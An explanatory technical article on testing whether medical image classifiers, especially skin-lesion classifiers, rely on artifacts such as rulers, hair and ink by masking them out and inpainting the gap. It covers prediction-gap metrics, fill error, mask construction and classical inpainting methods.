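# Removing artifacts from images by inpainting to test whether a classifier relies on them

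## What a removal counterfactual is and what it should measure

An image classifier takes a picture and returns a probability for each of several labels. For a photograph of a mole, the most important label is melanoma, the deadliest form of skin cancer. A classifier can reach good accuracy on such photographs while relying on something other than the mole. One way to test whether it relies on another object in the photograph is to erase that object from a test image, paint plausible skin in its place, and see whether the prediction changes.

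Clinicians place a small ruler next to a skin lesion to record its size and, as Attia and Mukherjee (2026) point out in *CAMEO*, they choose to measure the lesions they are worried about. In a collection of such photographs, rulers therefore appear more often beside cancers than beside harmless moles, so a network trained on the collection can lower its error by raising the melanoma probability whenever a ruler is in view. The ruler is an artifact, meaning something visible in the image that is not part of the thing being classified. Hair, surgical ink, watermarks and the measurement calipers on an ultrasound image are also artifacts. An artifact becomes a shortcut when a model uses it to predict the label because the two occurred together in training.

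To test for the ruler shortcut, one first marks the ruler's pixels, which form the mask. Inpainting replaces these pixels with plausible new ones, called the fill. The result is a removal counterfactual, a copy of the photograph meant to show the same mole without the ruler. The classifier then processes both images, and the difference between its outputs is the prediction gap. The test doesn't require retraining the classifier or looking inside it, so it can be used on a finished commercial product as well as a research model.

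### How common artifacts are in skin images

Much of the research on skin classifiers uses the public archive of the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC). Wegley, Hoog and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Artifact-Free Dermoscopy*, surveyed the 25,331 images in the archive's 2019 challenge set and found ruler marks in 3,445 of them (14 percent), surgical ink in 621 (2.5 percent) and vignetting in 9,187 (36 percent). Vignetting is the dark ring, or the dark corners, that a dermatoscope (the magnifier dermatologists use on skin) leaves at the edge of a picture. The ring's shape differs between devices and therefore between clinics, so a network can use it to tell where a picture came from, as Attia and Mukherjee note.

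Prevalence alone doesn't show which diagnosis the artifacts go with. For *The (de)biasing effect of GAN-based augmentation methods on skin lesion images*, Mikołajczyk, Majchrowska and Carrasco Limeros (2022) had a trained annotator label 1,000 benign and 1,000 malignant images from the 2019 and 2020 ISIC sets. Nearly four in five had at least one artifact. Rulers appeared in 211 benign and 287 malignant images, and dark frames in 57 and 251. Dense hair was more common in benign images, appearing in 110 of them and 50 malignant ones. Even among the benign images, 21 percent have rulers, well above the 14 percent of Wegley and colleagues, so this sample's large share of cancers cannot explain the difference between the two studies. The 2020 images may have more rulers, or the two teams may have differed on how much of a ruler must be visible to count.

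Bissoto, Valle and Avila (2020), in *Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models?*, labelled seven artifacts by hand in 2,594 ISIC images and correlated each with the diagnosis. They also trained a separate network to detect each artifact. The table below combines the correlations from their workshop slides with the detection results. A positive correlation means the artifact is more common in malignant images. AUC, the area under the ROC curve, is the chance that a detector scores a random image with the artifact above a random image without it, so guessing gives 50 percent.

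| Artifact | Correlation with malignancy | AUC of a network trained to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Ruler | 0.10 | 98.2% |
| Dark corners | 0.08 | 95.6% |
| Gel bubble | 0.01 | 85.3% |
| Ink markings | −0.07 | 97.8% |
| Hair | −0.08 | 94.0% |
| Gel border | −0.10 | 93.4% |
| Coloured patches | −0.13 | 98.2% |

So networks detect these artifacts easily, but no single artifact predicts the diagnosis well. Bissoto and colleagues suggest that a network might combine several weak cues, but they think it more likely that it relies on differences in equipment or procedure too subtle for a person to see. If they are right, a removal test will miss those differences, because people can only mask what they have noticed.

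A cue can also be very useful even when its correlation with the label is small. The coloured patches are oval calibration stickers. *Interpretations are Useful* (Rieger, Singh and colleagues, 2019) found them in about half of the benign images and none of the malignant ones in a larger download from the archive. *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models* (Nauta, Walsh and colleagues, 2021) counted them in 8,973 of 19,298 benign images and 0 of 2,506 malignant ones. The correlation between patches and malignancy is only −0.30, because most benign images have no patch either, but every image with a patch in that collection is labelled benign.

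Older evidence suggests that skin images hold a good deal of diagnostic signal outside the lesion. In *(De)Constructing Bias on Skin Lesion Datasets*, Bissoto, Fornaciali and colleagues (2019) trained and tested networks on images in which a black box hid the lesion and most of the picture. The networks still reached an AUC that the 2020 paper gives as 71.1 percent, against 67 percent for dermatologists looking at whole lesions on a separate benchmark. This doesn't show whether a classifier uses the same cues when the lesion is visible, because it was hidden in all the images these networks were given.

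### Why the test edits one image at a time

A simpler way to look for reliance, without editing any images, is to sort the test images into those with a ruler and those without, and compare accuracy. Weng, Pegios and colleagues (2023), in *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation*, reject this as proof of shortcut learning because the two groups may differ in other ways. They surely do, because the lesions beside rulers are the worrying ones, and their images come from the clinics that use rulers, with those clinics' cameras and lighting.

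Comparing images that have coloured patches with images that don't can overstate how much a classifier relies on the patches. Nauta and colleagues trained a classifier whose specificity (the share of benign lesions it calls benign) was 99.9 percent on benign images with patches and 53.7 percent on benign images without them, a difference of 46 points. When they inpainted the patches away, specificity fell by only 21 points, to 78.8 percent. Unless the fill itself distorted the result, more than half of the 46-point difference came from other differences between the two sets of images. Nauta and colleagues suspect that the images with patches were easier to classify.

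Correlation between an artifact and the label also doesn't show that a classifier relies on the artifact. In *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019) trained a network to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones when 90 percent of the horizontal bars were red and 90 percent of the vertical bars were green. With enough training data, recolouring a bar did not change the network's prediction. A well-known explanation method that looks for concepts in a network's internal activity still gave colour a score of 1.0. In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) found much the same with skin images. They tested a classifier whose training images had never contained a particular artifact, a microscope lens pasted into the picture, on test sets where the lens was increasingly correlated with melanoma. A linear probe, which tests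 whether a concept can be decoded from a network's internal layers, attributed up to 12 percent of the total importance to the lens, even though the classifier could not have learned to use it.

Editing a single photograph avoids all this, at least in principle, because the lesion, the patient and the camera stay the same and only the ruler goes. Goyal and colleagues define the effect of a concept C on a classifier f as an average over such interventions:

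E[f(image) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(image) | do(C = 0)]

Here "do" means setting the concept directly rather than selecting images that already have it. A removal test measures something slightly narrower because it averages only over images that originally had the artifact. Its result therefore holds for the kind of mole that clinicians put a ruler beside, but perhaps not for others.

One can also run the edit in reverse and paste an artifact into a clean photograph. Winkler, Sies and colleagues (2021), in *Association between different scale bars in dermoscopic images and diagnostic performance*, superimposed six manufacturers' scale bars on images of the same 130 lesions and gave them to a commercial classifier. Its specificity was 87.9 percent without a bar and somewhere between 0 and 43.9 percent with four of the six. Mikołajczyk and colleagues pasted rulers too, and their classifier moved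 in the opposite direction: on average 7.5 percent of malignant images switched to benign, and almost no benign image switched to malignant. Rulers go with malignancy in their data, so the correlation would have predicted the wrong sign. (The pasted rulers may have covered something important, of course. Insertion has its own editing errors.)

### Measuring the gap

Write f(x) for the melanoma probability that the classifier returns on the original image x, and f(x′) for its output on the filled image x′. The signed gap is f(x) − f(x′). If it is positive, the output fell when the ruler went. Suppose a tester removes the rulers from five photographs, and the classifier calls a lesion malignant at a probability of 0.5 or more:

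| Lesion | f(x) | f(x′) | Signed gap | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma A | 0.90 | 0.80 | +0.10 | malignant both times |
| Melanoma B | 0.60 | 0.40 | +0.20 | malignant, then benign |
| Melanoma C | 0.70 | 0.80 | −0.10 | malignant both times |
| Benign mole D | 0.60 | 0.30 | +0.30 | malignant, then benign |
| Benign mole E | 0.40 | 0.60 | −0.20 | benign, then malignant |

The mean signed gap is 0.06. The mean absolute difference (MAD), which drops the signs before averaging, is 0.18. Three of the five predictions cross the decision threshold, so the flip rate is 60 percent. Sensitivity, the share of melanomas the classifier calls malignant, falls from three of three to two of three. Specificity stays at one of two even though the predictions for both benign moles flipped.

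As the example shows, these measures can disagree badly. Opposite changes cancel in the signed mean and in specificity but not in the MAD, which therefore counts any jitter in the outputs as an effect. Flip rates depend on the threshold, which Nauta and colleagues set at 0.4 to catch more cancers. *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025) uses a flip rate and a signed confidence drop for a seal detector. It sets every confidence below 0.40 to zero before subtracting, so a fall from 0.41 to 0.39 counts as a drop of 0.41.

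Weng and colleagues used a diffusion model to add or remove ruler marks in ISIC images, and they report both the MAD and the signed mean of the prediction gaps. They trained one classifier on data in which every malignant image had a ruler and another on balanced data, where a ruler carried no information about the label. On images that originally had rulers, the mean signed gap was 0.15 for the first classifier and −0.04 for the second. The MAD, taken over removals and additions together, was 0.19 for the first and 0.09 for the second. Nearly half the MAD remained even though rulers were uninformative in the balanced data, most likely because the editing itself causes part of any prediction gap.

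### Reliance and fill error

The comparison one would like to make is with a third image, x∗: the photograph the camera would have taken had nobody put down the ruler. Adding and subtracting f(x∗) splits the prediction gap in two:

f(x) − f(x′) = [f(x) − f(x∗)] + [f(x∗) − f(x′)]

The first bracket is the classifier's reliance on the ruler. The second is fill error, the part of the gap caused by differences between the filled image and the true ruler-free photograph. A removal test measures only their sum. Benign mole D in the table above had a gap of 0.30. If its true ruler-free photograph would have scored 0.55, reliance is 0.05 and fill error is 0.25, so most of the gap is fill error. If that photograph would have scored 0.20, reliance is 0.40 and fill error is −0.10, so the gap understates reliance.

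The same split holds for the mean signed gap, and for changes in sensitivity and specificity if the classifier's yes-or-no decisions replace its probabilities. It doesn't hold for the MAD, which has only an upper bound, the mean size of the reliance plus the mean size of the fill error.

Sometimes x∗ exists. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) imaged 130 lesions with and without violet surgical ink and ran a commercial classifier on both sets. Specificity was 84.1 percent without ink and 45.8 percent with it, so reliance on the ink lowered specificity by 38.3 points, a figure measured without any inpainting. The study also removed the ink by cropping the images to the lesion, which raised specificity to 97.2 percent. Someone with only the marked and cropped images would have attributed a 51.4-point drop to the ink, but 13.1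 of those points came from the cropping. Inpainting is a less crude edit than cropping, but any effect it has on the classifier is included in the estimate in the same way.

With inpainting, fill error has three sources. One is fill traces, the statistical signs that pixels are synthetic, such as missing camera noise, overly smooth texture, or a seam along the edge of the mask. A classifier may respond to these traces regardless of what the fill depicts, and the error can go in either direction. Inpainting can also change pixels outside the mask. Latent diffusion models, a common kind of image generator, use an autoencoder to compress and reconstruct the whole image, which alters pixels everywhere. Testers can estimate the effect of editing alone with a control fill, which is the same kind of fill applied where there is no artifact. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness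 in Visual Language Models* (2026) reports a whole-image version of this check, in which an edit with instructions to preserve the image shifted a model's outputs much less than removing an object did.

Fill error also arises when inpainting removes real content or adds content that wasn't there. When Nauta and colleagues inpainted random ovals in patch-free images, many of the largest drops in melanoma probability came from ovals that had covered part of the lesion. Similarly, if a ruler touches the edge of a melanoma and inpainting erases both, the effect of losing the melanoma can be mistaken for reliance on the ruler.

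The remaining source is residue, any part of the artifact that survives the erasure, such as a shadow or an uncovered edge. Residue usually keeps f(x′) close to f(x), so it tends to hide a shortcut. It can also spoil the fill. Nauta and colleagues found that their masks, which came from earlier work, did not always cover the whole patch, and they worried that an inpainting model would use the leftover colour to "repair" the patch instead of removing it. They widened the masks, which makes residue less likely but also covers more real skin and, where the artifact lies close to the lesion, more of the lesion.

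## Locating the artifact and drawing the mask

To make a mask, a tester has to decide for every pixel whether it belongs to the artifact. People can do this by hand. Wegley and colleagues did so for surgical ink, tracing each mark in an image editor and then having three reviewers check the results. That is feasible for 621 images with ink, but not for fine hair in many thousands. Most masks therefore come from software that exploits some visible property of the artifact, such as its colour or its thinness. (Some diffusion-based editors find the mask themselves while they generate the fill.)

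### Hair

The black-hat filter, which is widely used to find hair, picks out dark things narrower than a small window. It begins with an operation called closing, in which dilation replaces each pixel with the brightest value in the window around it, and erosion then replaces each pixel of the result with the darkest value in its window. The filter then subtracts the original image from the closed one to give the black-hat image.

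In a row of pixels with brightness 180, 180, 95, 90, 180, 180, the two dark pixels are a hair. Dilation with a five-pixel window turns the whole row to 180, erosion leaves it there, and subtracting the original row gives 0, 0, 85, 90, 0, 0. With a mole 40 pixels wide, dilation only trims the edges and erosion restores them, so the subtraction gives zero and the mole is left out of the mask.

A threshold then turns the differences into a mask. Pınar, Yağın and colleagues (2026), in *A Reproducible and Explainable Deep Learning Framework for Dermoscopic Image Analysis*, use a cross-shaped window of 17 × 17 pixels and mark every pixel where the difference exceeds 10, on a brightness scale from 0 to 255. The threshold is 25 in *Advanced Deep Learning Models for Melanoma Diagnosis in Computer-Aided Skin Cancer Detection* and 50 in *AttenUNeT X with iterative feedback mechanisms*. A hair 30 levels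 darker than the skin would be masked at the first two thresholds but not at the third. Pale hair is even harder to detect. Jütte, Patel and Roth (2024), in *Advancing dermoscopy through a synthetic hair benchmark dataset*, point out that blonde and grey hair contrasts little with the skin, and a hair brighter than the surrounding skin doesn't show up in a black-hat image at all.

The filter is also not specific to hair. *AI-driven skin cancer detection from smartphone images* uses it for nearly the opposite purpose, to bring out the dark spots and edges of the lesion.

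One remedy is to require that the dark pixels form a line. The Hough transform describes a line by its angle θ and its distance ρ from the origin, where ρ = x cos θ + y sin θ for every point (x, y) on the line. Each dark pixel adds one count to every (ρ, θ) pair whose line passes through it, so a pair with a high count marks a line in the image. Hairs curve, so Ashour, Abd El-Wahab and colleagues cut the image into blocks of 50 × 50 pixels, within which most hairs are nearly straight (*Cascaded Hough Transform-Based Hair Mask Generation and Harmonic Inpainting*, 2022). They bridge gaps of up to five pixels in a line and discard lines shorter than five pixels.

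The accuracy of Ashour and colleagues' masks is hard to judge. For real images, they compared their masks with the output of DullRazor, an older hair-removal program, so a high score means agreement with DullRazor. DullRazor's error was 30.7 percent in one earlier study they review, which used 40 images with hand-drawn masks, and 47.1 percent in another small study. They also pasted simulated hair onto clean images, which gives a true reference, but in that test they scored the finished picture, not the mask.

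Neural networks trained on hand-corrected masks do better. Wegley and colleagues drafted their hair and ruler masks with a network called ChimeraNet and corrected them by hand where necessary. On another skin collection, ChimeraNet had labelled 98.23 percent of pixels correctly, with a Jaccard index of 0.65. The Jaccard index, also called intersection over union (IoU), is the number of pixels marked in both the predicted and the true mask, divided by the number marked in at least one of them. It is more informative than accuracy here because most pixels contain no hair. If both figures describe the same pixels, hair covered only 3 to 5 percent of the average image, and a blank mask would have been 95 to 97 percent accurate.

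Saad and Mahi (2025), in *SegFormer Fine-Tuning with Dropout*, report a much higher IoU of 0.932. They trained a transformer network on 500 images from Hossain, Singha Roy and colleagues (2023), *A skin lesion hair mask dataset with fine-grained annotations*, in which three annotators corrected masks drafted by a network. But the reported IoU is an average over hair and background, and background is easy to segment. Since the background's IoU cannot exceed 1, the IoU for hair alone could be as low as 0.864. That is still far above ChimeraNet's 0.65, though the two were tested on different images. In each round, Saad and Mahi also used the same 50 images to decide when to stop training and to score the result, which tends to inflate the score.

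These networks have mostly been trained on dermoscopy images. According to *Hair Segmentation and Skin Characterization on Macroscopic Dermatological Images* (2026), they perform poorly on ordinary skin photographs, where hair is shorter and fainter and the lighting varies.

### Rulers, ink and coloured patches

The Hough transform suits rulers better than hair, because rulers are straight. In *DermArtifactDB*, Gómez-Martínez, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (2026) use it to find line segments, then keep only those within 10 degrees of the most common direction. This is enough to decide whether a ruler is present, which is all their dataset records, but it would not be enough to draw a mask. The graduation marks run at right angles to the ruler's edge, so the filter keeps either the edge or the marks, but not both, and it ignores the numerals.

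Gómez-Martínez and colleagues count a ruler as present even if only one graduation mark shows, which may be why they found rulers in 20.3 percent of 19,000 images from the 2019 ISIC set, more than Wegley and colleagues did. Such slivers at the image border are also the parts a mask is most likely to miss. The Gómez-Martínez team's two automatic methods disagreed about rulers in 1,268 of the images, but two annotators working separately on the labels sent for review reached a kappa of 0.98 for rulers, where 1 is perfect agreement.

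Wegley and colleagues released masks that combine hair and ruler in a single file. Filling such a mask to test reliance on the ruler also removes the hair, so the prediction gap reflects the loss of both.

Ink has to be detected by colour. Gómez-Martínez and colleagues look for at least 300 strongly blue pixels, which misses the red and green ink that Wegley and colleagues also found. Mistakes inside the lesion are more worrying. Gómez-Martínez and colleagues list blue-white veil among the things most often confused with ink. It is a hazy blue area that dermatologists treat as a warning sign of melanoma. If the mask covers the veil, inpainting removes it, and any resulting change in the classifier's output can be mistaken for reliance on ink. Excluding the lesion from the mask would prevent this, but clinicians sometimes draw on the lesion itself, and that ink would remain in the image.

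Coloured calibration patches are the easiest of these artifacts to find. Nauta and colleagues used masks from a two-step method. The SLIC algorithm first groups neighbouring pixels of similar colour into small regions called superpixels. The method then compares each region's colour with an average skin tone and marks the regions that differ strongly. It does this in two colour systems, the usual red, green and blue (RGB) and hue, saturation and value (HSV), which separates the kind of colour from its strength and brightness. Working with regions keeps a few odd pixels in the skin out of the mask. The automatic methods of Gómez-Martínez and colleagues, which also use colour, disagreed about patches in only 4 of the 19,000 images.

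### Calipers and text

An ordinary ultrasound image is grey, so any strong colour in it must come from the scanner's overlay. In *Removing confounding information from fetal ultrasound images*, Mikolaj, Lin and colleagues (2023) used a threshold in HSV to find text and calipers inside the clinically relevant area, because these were always yellow in their training scans. The threshold would have missed grey text in the corner, so they blacked out everything outside the cone-shaped field of view. *Benchmarking Self-Supervised Models for Cardiac Ultrasound View Classification* (2026) also combines a colour threshold with a mask for the field of view. White calipers inside the cone would need another method.

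A mask that covers every yellow pixel can still reveal where the calipers were. Mikolaj and colleagues first filled their masks with black boxes, which showed the calipers' positions and arrangement. This matters because the distance and angle between two calipers suggest what the sonographer was measuring, such as a head or a thigh bone.

Arrows and labels drawn on teaching images come in any colour, so a fixed threshold won't find them all. In *MedQA-MM*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to screen images for marks that give away the answer to an exam question. For each image they chose to repair, they located the mark, edited only a masked crop around it and pasted the crop back. They made 200 pairs of original and edited images. Human reviewers checked a sample of 46 edits and judged 45 valid.

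### Dilation

Almost everyone enlarges the mask before filling it. They use the same dilation as in the black-hat filter but apply it to the mask, so any pixel close enough to a marked pixel becomes marked too. A 3 × 3 element adds one pixel on each side, and a 9 × 9 element adds four.

Detectors tend to miss the artifact's edge. Software smooths the outline of a yellow caliper by mixing yellow with the grey beneath, and resizing or compressing the image spreads the colour further. The outermost pixels are then only faintly yellow and fall below the threshold. Missing these few pixels does disproportionate harm because inpainting takes its colours from just outside the mask. Suppose the mask covers a blue sticker except for a rim one pixel wide. Every pixel bordering the mask is then blue, so a method that extends the surrounding colours inward paints a new blue oval and "repairs" the patch,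 as Nauta and colleagues feared.

| Work | What it erased | Pixels added on each side |
|---|---|---|
| Mikolaj and colleagues | Text and calipers in fetal ultrasound | 1 (3 × 3 element) |
| *Benchmarking Self-Supervised Models for Cardiac Ultrasound View Classification* | Coloured annotations in heart ultrasound | 2 (5 × 5 element) |
| Nauta and colleagues | Coloured patches in skin images 224 pixels wide | 4 (9 × 9 ellipse) |

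Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues (2026), in *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images*, dilate the mask by 5 pixels. They erase lesions rather than artifacts from colonoscopy, X-ray, ultrasound, MRI and CT images, but a rim left outside the mask causes the same problem.

A number of pixels means little without the size of the image. Four pixels on an image 224 pixels wide correspond to about 18 on one 1,024 pixels wide. The shape of the artifact matters as well. Adding four pixels on each side of an oval patch of 60 × 40 pixels enlarges its area by 36 percent. The same dilation turns a hair two pixels wide into a strip ten pixels wide, five times the area, and most of what the fill then replaces is skin or lesion. (The area of the mask can also affect the prediction gap directly.)

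A wider mask may also reach a nearby object, whose colour the fill will then spread into the hole. *DABACO* (2026) dilated its masks by two pixels and erased square printed markers from photographs of screens. Where a marker lay close to the screen's dark frame, the fill spread the frame's colour into the hole and left a dark diagonal corner. More dilation would only have brought the hole closer to the frame.

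### What a wrong mask erases or leaves

A mask can include pixels that don't belong to the artifact (false positives) or miss pixels that do (false negatives). In skin images, the most troublesome false positives come from pigment network, a mesh of brown lines that dermatologists examine when judging a mole. *Automatic Localization of Five Relevant Dermoscopic Structures Based on YOLOv8* skips hair removal partly because a hair remover could mistake these lines for hairs and delete them. More than half the images in its dataset (1,523 of 2,594) show a pigment network. Small blood vessels can also be mistaken for hairs because they are thin and darker than the skin around them. If the mask covers either structure, inpainting replaces diagnostic detail with smooth skin.

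False negatives in the mask leave parts of the artifact in the image. These are usually faint hairs or the soft shadow beside a ruler, because both differ only slightly from plain skin. Gurram and colleagues warn that automatically erasing a lesion can leave secondary signs of it. Artifacts have secondary signs too, such as the dent a ruler presses into the skin, which a detector trained to find rulers will not mark.

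Lowering a detector's threshold reduces false negatives but increases false positives. This is worth doing for a ruler in the corner of the picture, but not for hair crossing a melanoma, where false positives can mask parts of the lesion.

Measuring these errors requires exact masks, and hand-drawn ones are only approximate. *OASIS*, by Sizikova, Saharkhiz and colleagues, simulates skin in three dimensions and renders each scene with and without an artifact, which gives a pixel-exact mask and a true artifact-free version of the same image. Its 48,642 images include hair, rulers, calibration charts, dark frames and blood vessels. However, it leaves out the hardest case, in which a ruler or chart covers the lesion, because the simulator places these objects near the image edge and only when the lesion is small.

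### Semi-transparent watermarks

A semi-transparent watermark differs from everything above because the picture underneath is still partly visible. Each pixel under the mark is a weighted average:

I = aW + (1 − a)J

Here I is the brightness in the marked image, W is the brightness of the watermark, J is the hidden brightness of the original picture, and a is the watermark's opacity, from 0 (invisible) to 1 (solid). If a and W are known, simple algebra recovers the original without any inpainting:

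J = (I − aW) / (1 − a)

With a = 0.4, W = 255 and I = 180, the watermark contributes 0.4 × 255 = 102. Subtracting that from 180 leaves 78, and dividing by 1 − a = 0.6 gives J = 130.

The division also magnifies errors. If rounding or compression has changed I by a small amount e, the recovered value is off by e / (1 − a), about 1.67e in this example. At an opacity of 0.95 the factor is 20, so rounding I by half a brightness level can shift the result by ten levels. Only errors that arise after the watermark is added grow this way. Camera noise was already part of J, so blending multiplied it by 1 − a and the division restores it to its original size.

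When the same watermark sits in the same place on many images, one can estimate its opacity a and brightness W from the collection. Blending multiplies the variation between images by 1 − a. If brightness under the mark varies 0.6 times as much as brightness just beside it, then a is about 0.4. If the average brightness is 192 under the mark and 150 beside it, then W = (192 − 0.6 × 150) / 0.4 = 255. This assumes that, without the mark, brightness would have had about the same average and variation in both places.

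A wrong estimate of a leaves a trace of the artifact in the recovered image. If the tester in the first example had used 0.35 for a, the recovered value would have been about 140 instead of 130. Over a dark lesion with a true brightness of 30, the same mistake gives 47, so the trace is strongest where the lesion is darkest.

Where the watermark is solid, 1 − a is zero and nothing of J remains, so inpainting is the only option. Inpainting is also safer when the opacity is close to 1, when heavy compression has altered the pixels after blending, or when there is only one marked image and no record of how the mark was made. A tester can use both methods on one watermark, inverting the blend where it is translucent and inpainting where it is solid.

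## Classical fills: interpolation, fast marching and patch copying

Classical fills compute new values for the masked pixels from the visible part of the same image and need no training data. Most spread the surrounding colours into the hole, which works well for narrow gaps but blurs wide ones. Patch copying fills the hole with small squares from elsewhere in the image, which keeps the texture but can add things that were never there.

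### Interpolation

DullRazor, the program that Ashour and colleagues used as their reference, fills a hair one pixel at a time. As Wighton, Lee and Atkins explain in *Dermascopic hair disocclusion using inpainting*, it looks at right angles to the hair for the nearest clean pixel on each side. If those two pixels have brightness A and B and lie at distances a and b, the new value is

I = (bA + aB) / (a + b)

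On even skin with a brightness of 180, linear interpolation replaces a hair four pixels wide with pixels of 180, which is about right. If one side of the hair is skin at 180 and the other is lesion at 80, the four pixels become 160, 140, 120 and 100, which makes a gradual ramp where the real image has an edge.

The amount of edge lost depends on the angle at which the lesion border meets the hair. If the border crosses the hair at right angles, the two clean pixels are always on the same side of the border, and the edge stays sharp. At 45 degrees, a stretch of hair as long as the hair is wide has skin on one side and lesion on the other. At 10 degrees, that stretch is almost six times as long. Dense hair is also harder to fill because the program has to choose an interpolation direction, and there may be no good one where hairs cross. The method also doesn't ensure that neighbouring filled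 pixels match, so the result can be streaky. Bilinear interpolation uses two directions, but it still averages across edges.

### Harmonic and Navier–Stokes inpainting

Harmonic inpainting treats the hole as a surface to be made as smooth as possible. It keeps the pixels around the rim fixed and chooses the values inside, u, that minimise the total squared slope, ∫|∇u|². The solution satisfies Laplace's equation, Δu = 0, which on a pixel grid means that each filled pixel equals the average of its four neighbours:

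u(i, j) = ¼ [u(i−1, j) + u(i+1, j) + u(i, j−1) + u(i, j+1)]

A program can start from any guess and apply this rule repeatedly until the values stop changing. Each filled pixel ends up no darker than the darkest pixel on the rim and no brighter than the brightest. If a round hole sits on a lesion border, with skin at 180 on one half of its rim and lesion at 80 on the other, the centre is filled with 130 and the border becomes a gradual transition from skin to lesion.

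The method is fairly fast. Ashour and colleagues measured 22 seconds for it, compared with 139 to 422 seconds for four equations that are more elaborate. They then smoothed the result with a median filter. A removal test should skip that step because it can change pixels outside the mask.

Bertalmío, Bertozzi and Sapiro, in *Navier-Stokes, Fluid Dynamics, and Image and Video Inpainting*, try to continue edges into the hole. They work with isophotes, which are lines of equal brightness, like the contours on a map. The Laplacian ΔI measures how far a pixel departs from the average of its neighbours. Harmonic inpainting sets it to zero throughout the hole, whereas Bertalmío and colleagues carry its value in from outside, along the isophotes, until

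∇⊥I · ∇(ΔI) = 0

Here ∇⊥I points along the isophote, so the equation requires that ΔI stay constant along each line of equal brightness. A steady two-dimensional flow without friction obeys the same equation, with brightness as the stream function (whose contours are the paths of the fluid) and ΔI as the vorticity, or local spin. The algorithm can therefore borrow from fluid dynamics:

1. Compute w = ΔI, using the surrounding pixels to set its values on the rim.
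2. Move w a small step along the isophotes, with a little diffusion for stability.
3. Solve ΔI = w for the new brightness, holding the rim fixed.
4. Repeat, typically 300 times, sharpening edges every few rounds with a diffusion step that smooths along edges more than across them.

This took a few seconds on an ordinary PC of the time. A harmonic fill matches only the brightness at the hole's edge, so a line may kink where it enters the hole. The Navier–Stokes fill also matches the line's direction. But the equation alone doesn't determine the fill, because one could add a bull's-eye pattern in the middle of the hole and still satisfy it. The diffusion and the starting values determine which solution results. Bertalmío and colleagues acknowledge that they have not dealt with texture.

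### Telea's fast marching

Telea (2004), in *An Image Inpainting Technique Based on the Fast Marching Method*, fills each pixel once, from the edge of the hole inwards, instead of making repeated passes. The filling order depends on T, the distance from each masked pixel to the hole's original edge, which satisfies |∇T| = 1 with T = 0 on the edge. The program keeps the current front in a list sorted by T, advances from the pixel with the smallest T, fills any empty neighbours, and adds them to the list.

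To fill a pixel p, it looks at the known pixels q within a small radius, usually three to ten pixels. Each q supplies a prediction, namely its own brightness extended along its local slope, and the new value is a weighted average of the predictions:

I(p) = Σ w(p, q) [I(q) + ∇I(q) · (p − q)] / Σ w(p, q)

The weight w is a product of three factors:

- Direction: (p − q)/|p − q| · N, where N is the direction in which the front is moving. Pixels directly behind the front count most.
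- Distance: 1/|p − q|², so nearby pixels count more.
- Level: 1/(1 + |T(p) − T(q)|), which favours pixels about as far from the original edge as p is.

For example, two known pixels directly behind p, at distances of one and two pixels, have weights of 1 × 1 × 1/2 = 0.5 and 1 × 1/4 × 1/3 ≈ 0.083, so the nearer one counts six times as much.

The running time grows in proportion to the area of the hole. On an 800 MHz computer, Telea filled 15 percent of an 800 × 600 image in under three seconds. An earlier method based on differential equations took at least two and a half minutes and gave almost the same picture. Telea's method produces visible blurring in holes more than 10 to 15 pixels thick, especially where a sharp edge meets the hole at a shallow angle.

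Software for skin images often uses fast marching. *Supervised Saliency Map Driven Segmentation of Lesions in Dermoscopic Images* (Jahanifar, Zamani Tajeddin and colleagues, 2017) uses it to fill hair and ruler marks before outlining the lesion. The fill loses texture, but that probably matters less for an outline than for a diagnosis.

### Patch copying

*Region Filling and Object Removal by Exemplar-Based Image Inpainting* (Criminisi, Pérez and Toyama, 2004) fills the hole with small squares copied from elsewhere in the picture. The squares are 9 × 9 pixels by default, but they should be slightly larger than the largest repeating element of the texture. The algorithm repeats three steps until the hole is full.

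To determine where to fill next, the method first computes a priority P(p) = C(p) D(p) for each pixel p on the edge of the hole. The confidence C(p) is the average confidence of the pixels in the square around p, where original pixels start at 1 and missing ones at 0. The data term is D(p) = |∇⊥I · n|/255, where n is perpendicular to the edge of the hole. D(p) is large where a strong line runs straight into the hole.

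Suppose the hole is a large rectangle. In the middle of a side, 36 of the 81 pixels in the square are known, so C = 0.44. At a corner, 56 are known, so C = 0.69. If a lesion border with a brightness step of 100 meets the middle of the side at a right angle, D is 0.39 and the priority is 0.17. A corner in faintly textured skin, with steps of about 10, has a priority of 0.03. The algorithm therefore extends the lesion border into the hole first and then fills in the skin around it. Filling the hole ring by ring from the outside, as fast marching does, can bend a straight line. Criminisi and colleagues show a horizon deformed in this way.

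Next, the algorithm searches the rest of the picture for the square with the smallest sum of squared colour differences from the known pixels around p, and copies the missing pixels from that square. Finally, it gives the copied pixels p's confidence, so confidence falls towards the middle of the hole.

The search makes patch copying slower than fast marching. Removing a bungee jumper who covered 12 percent of a 205 × 307 image took 18 seconds. Criminisi and colleagues warn that the method fails when the picture contains nothing similar to what is missing, and that it isn't designed for curved structures. They also cut a hole in a photograph of typewritten text, and the algorithm filled it with lettering that looked plausible but made little sense. The equivalent error in an image of a mole would be a convincing patch of pigment network where there was none.

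A version of patch copying for dermoscopy first models hairs and ruler marks as curved lines, then uses image features to guide the copying so that it preserves the structures dermatologists look for.

### Which fill suits which artifact

For a thin hair across smooth skin, any of these methods is adequate. Wighton and colleagues drew single black hairs three pixels wide on a photograph of a mole and found that DullRazor was about as accurate as an earlier isophote method by Bertalmío and others.

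A ruler is usually far wider than the 10 to 15 pixels that fast marching can fill without visible blur, so patch copying is the better choice if there is enough plain skin to copy from. Criminisi and colleagues' method lets the user choose the source region, so a tester can exclude the lesion and avoid copying pigment into the skin beside it.

Removing a mark that crosses a lesion border requires a method that continues edges. Navier–Stokes inpainting can continue the border across a hair, and patch copying can continue it across a wider mark. But if a ruler hides a long stretch of border, no fill can recover its true shape, and patch copying will tend to draw it straight. Border shape is one of the standard criteria for judging a mole, so a straightened border could lower the classifier's melanoma probability even if the classifier ignores rulers.

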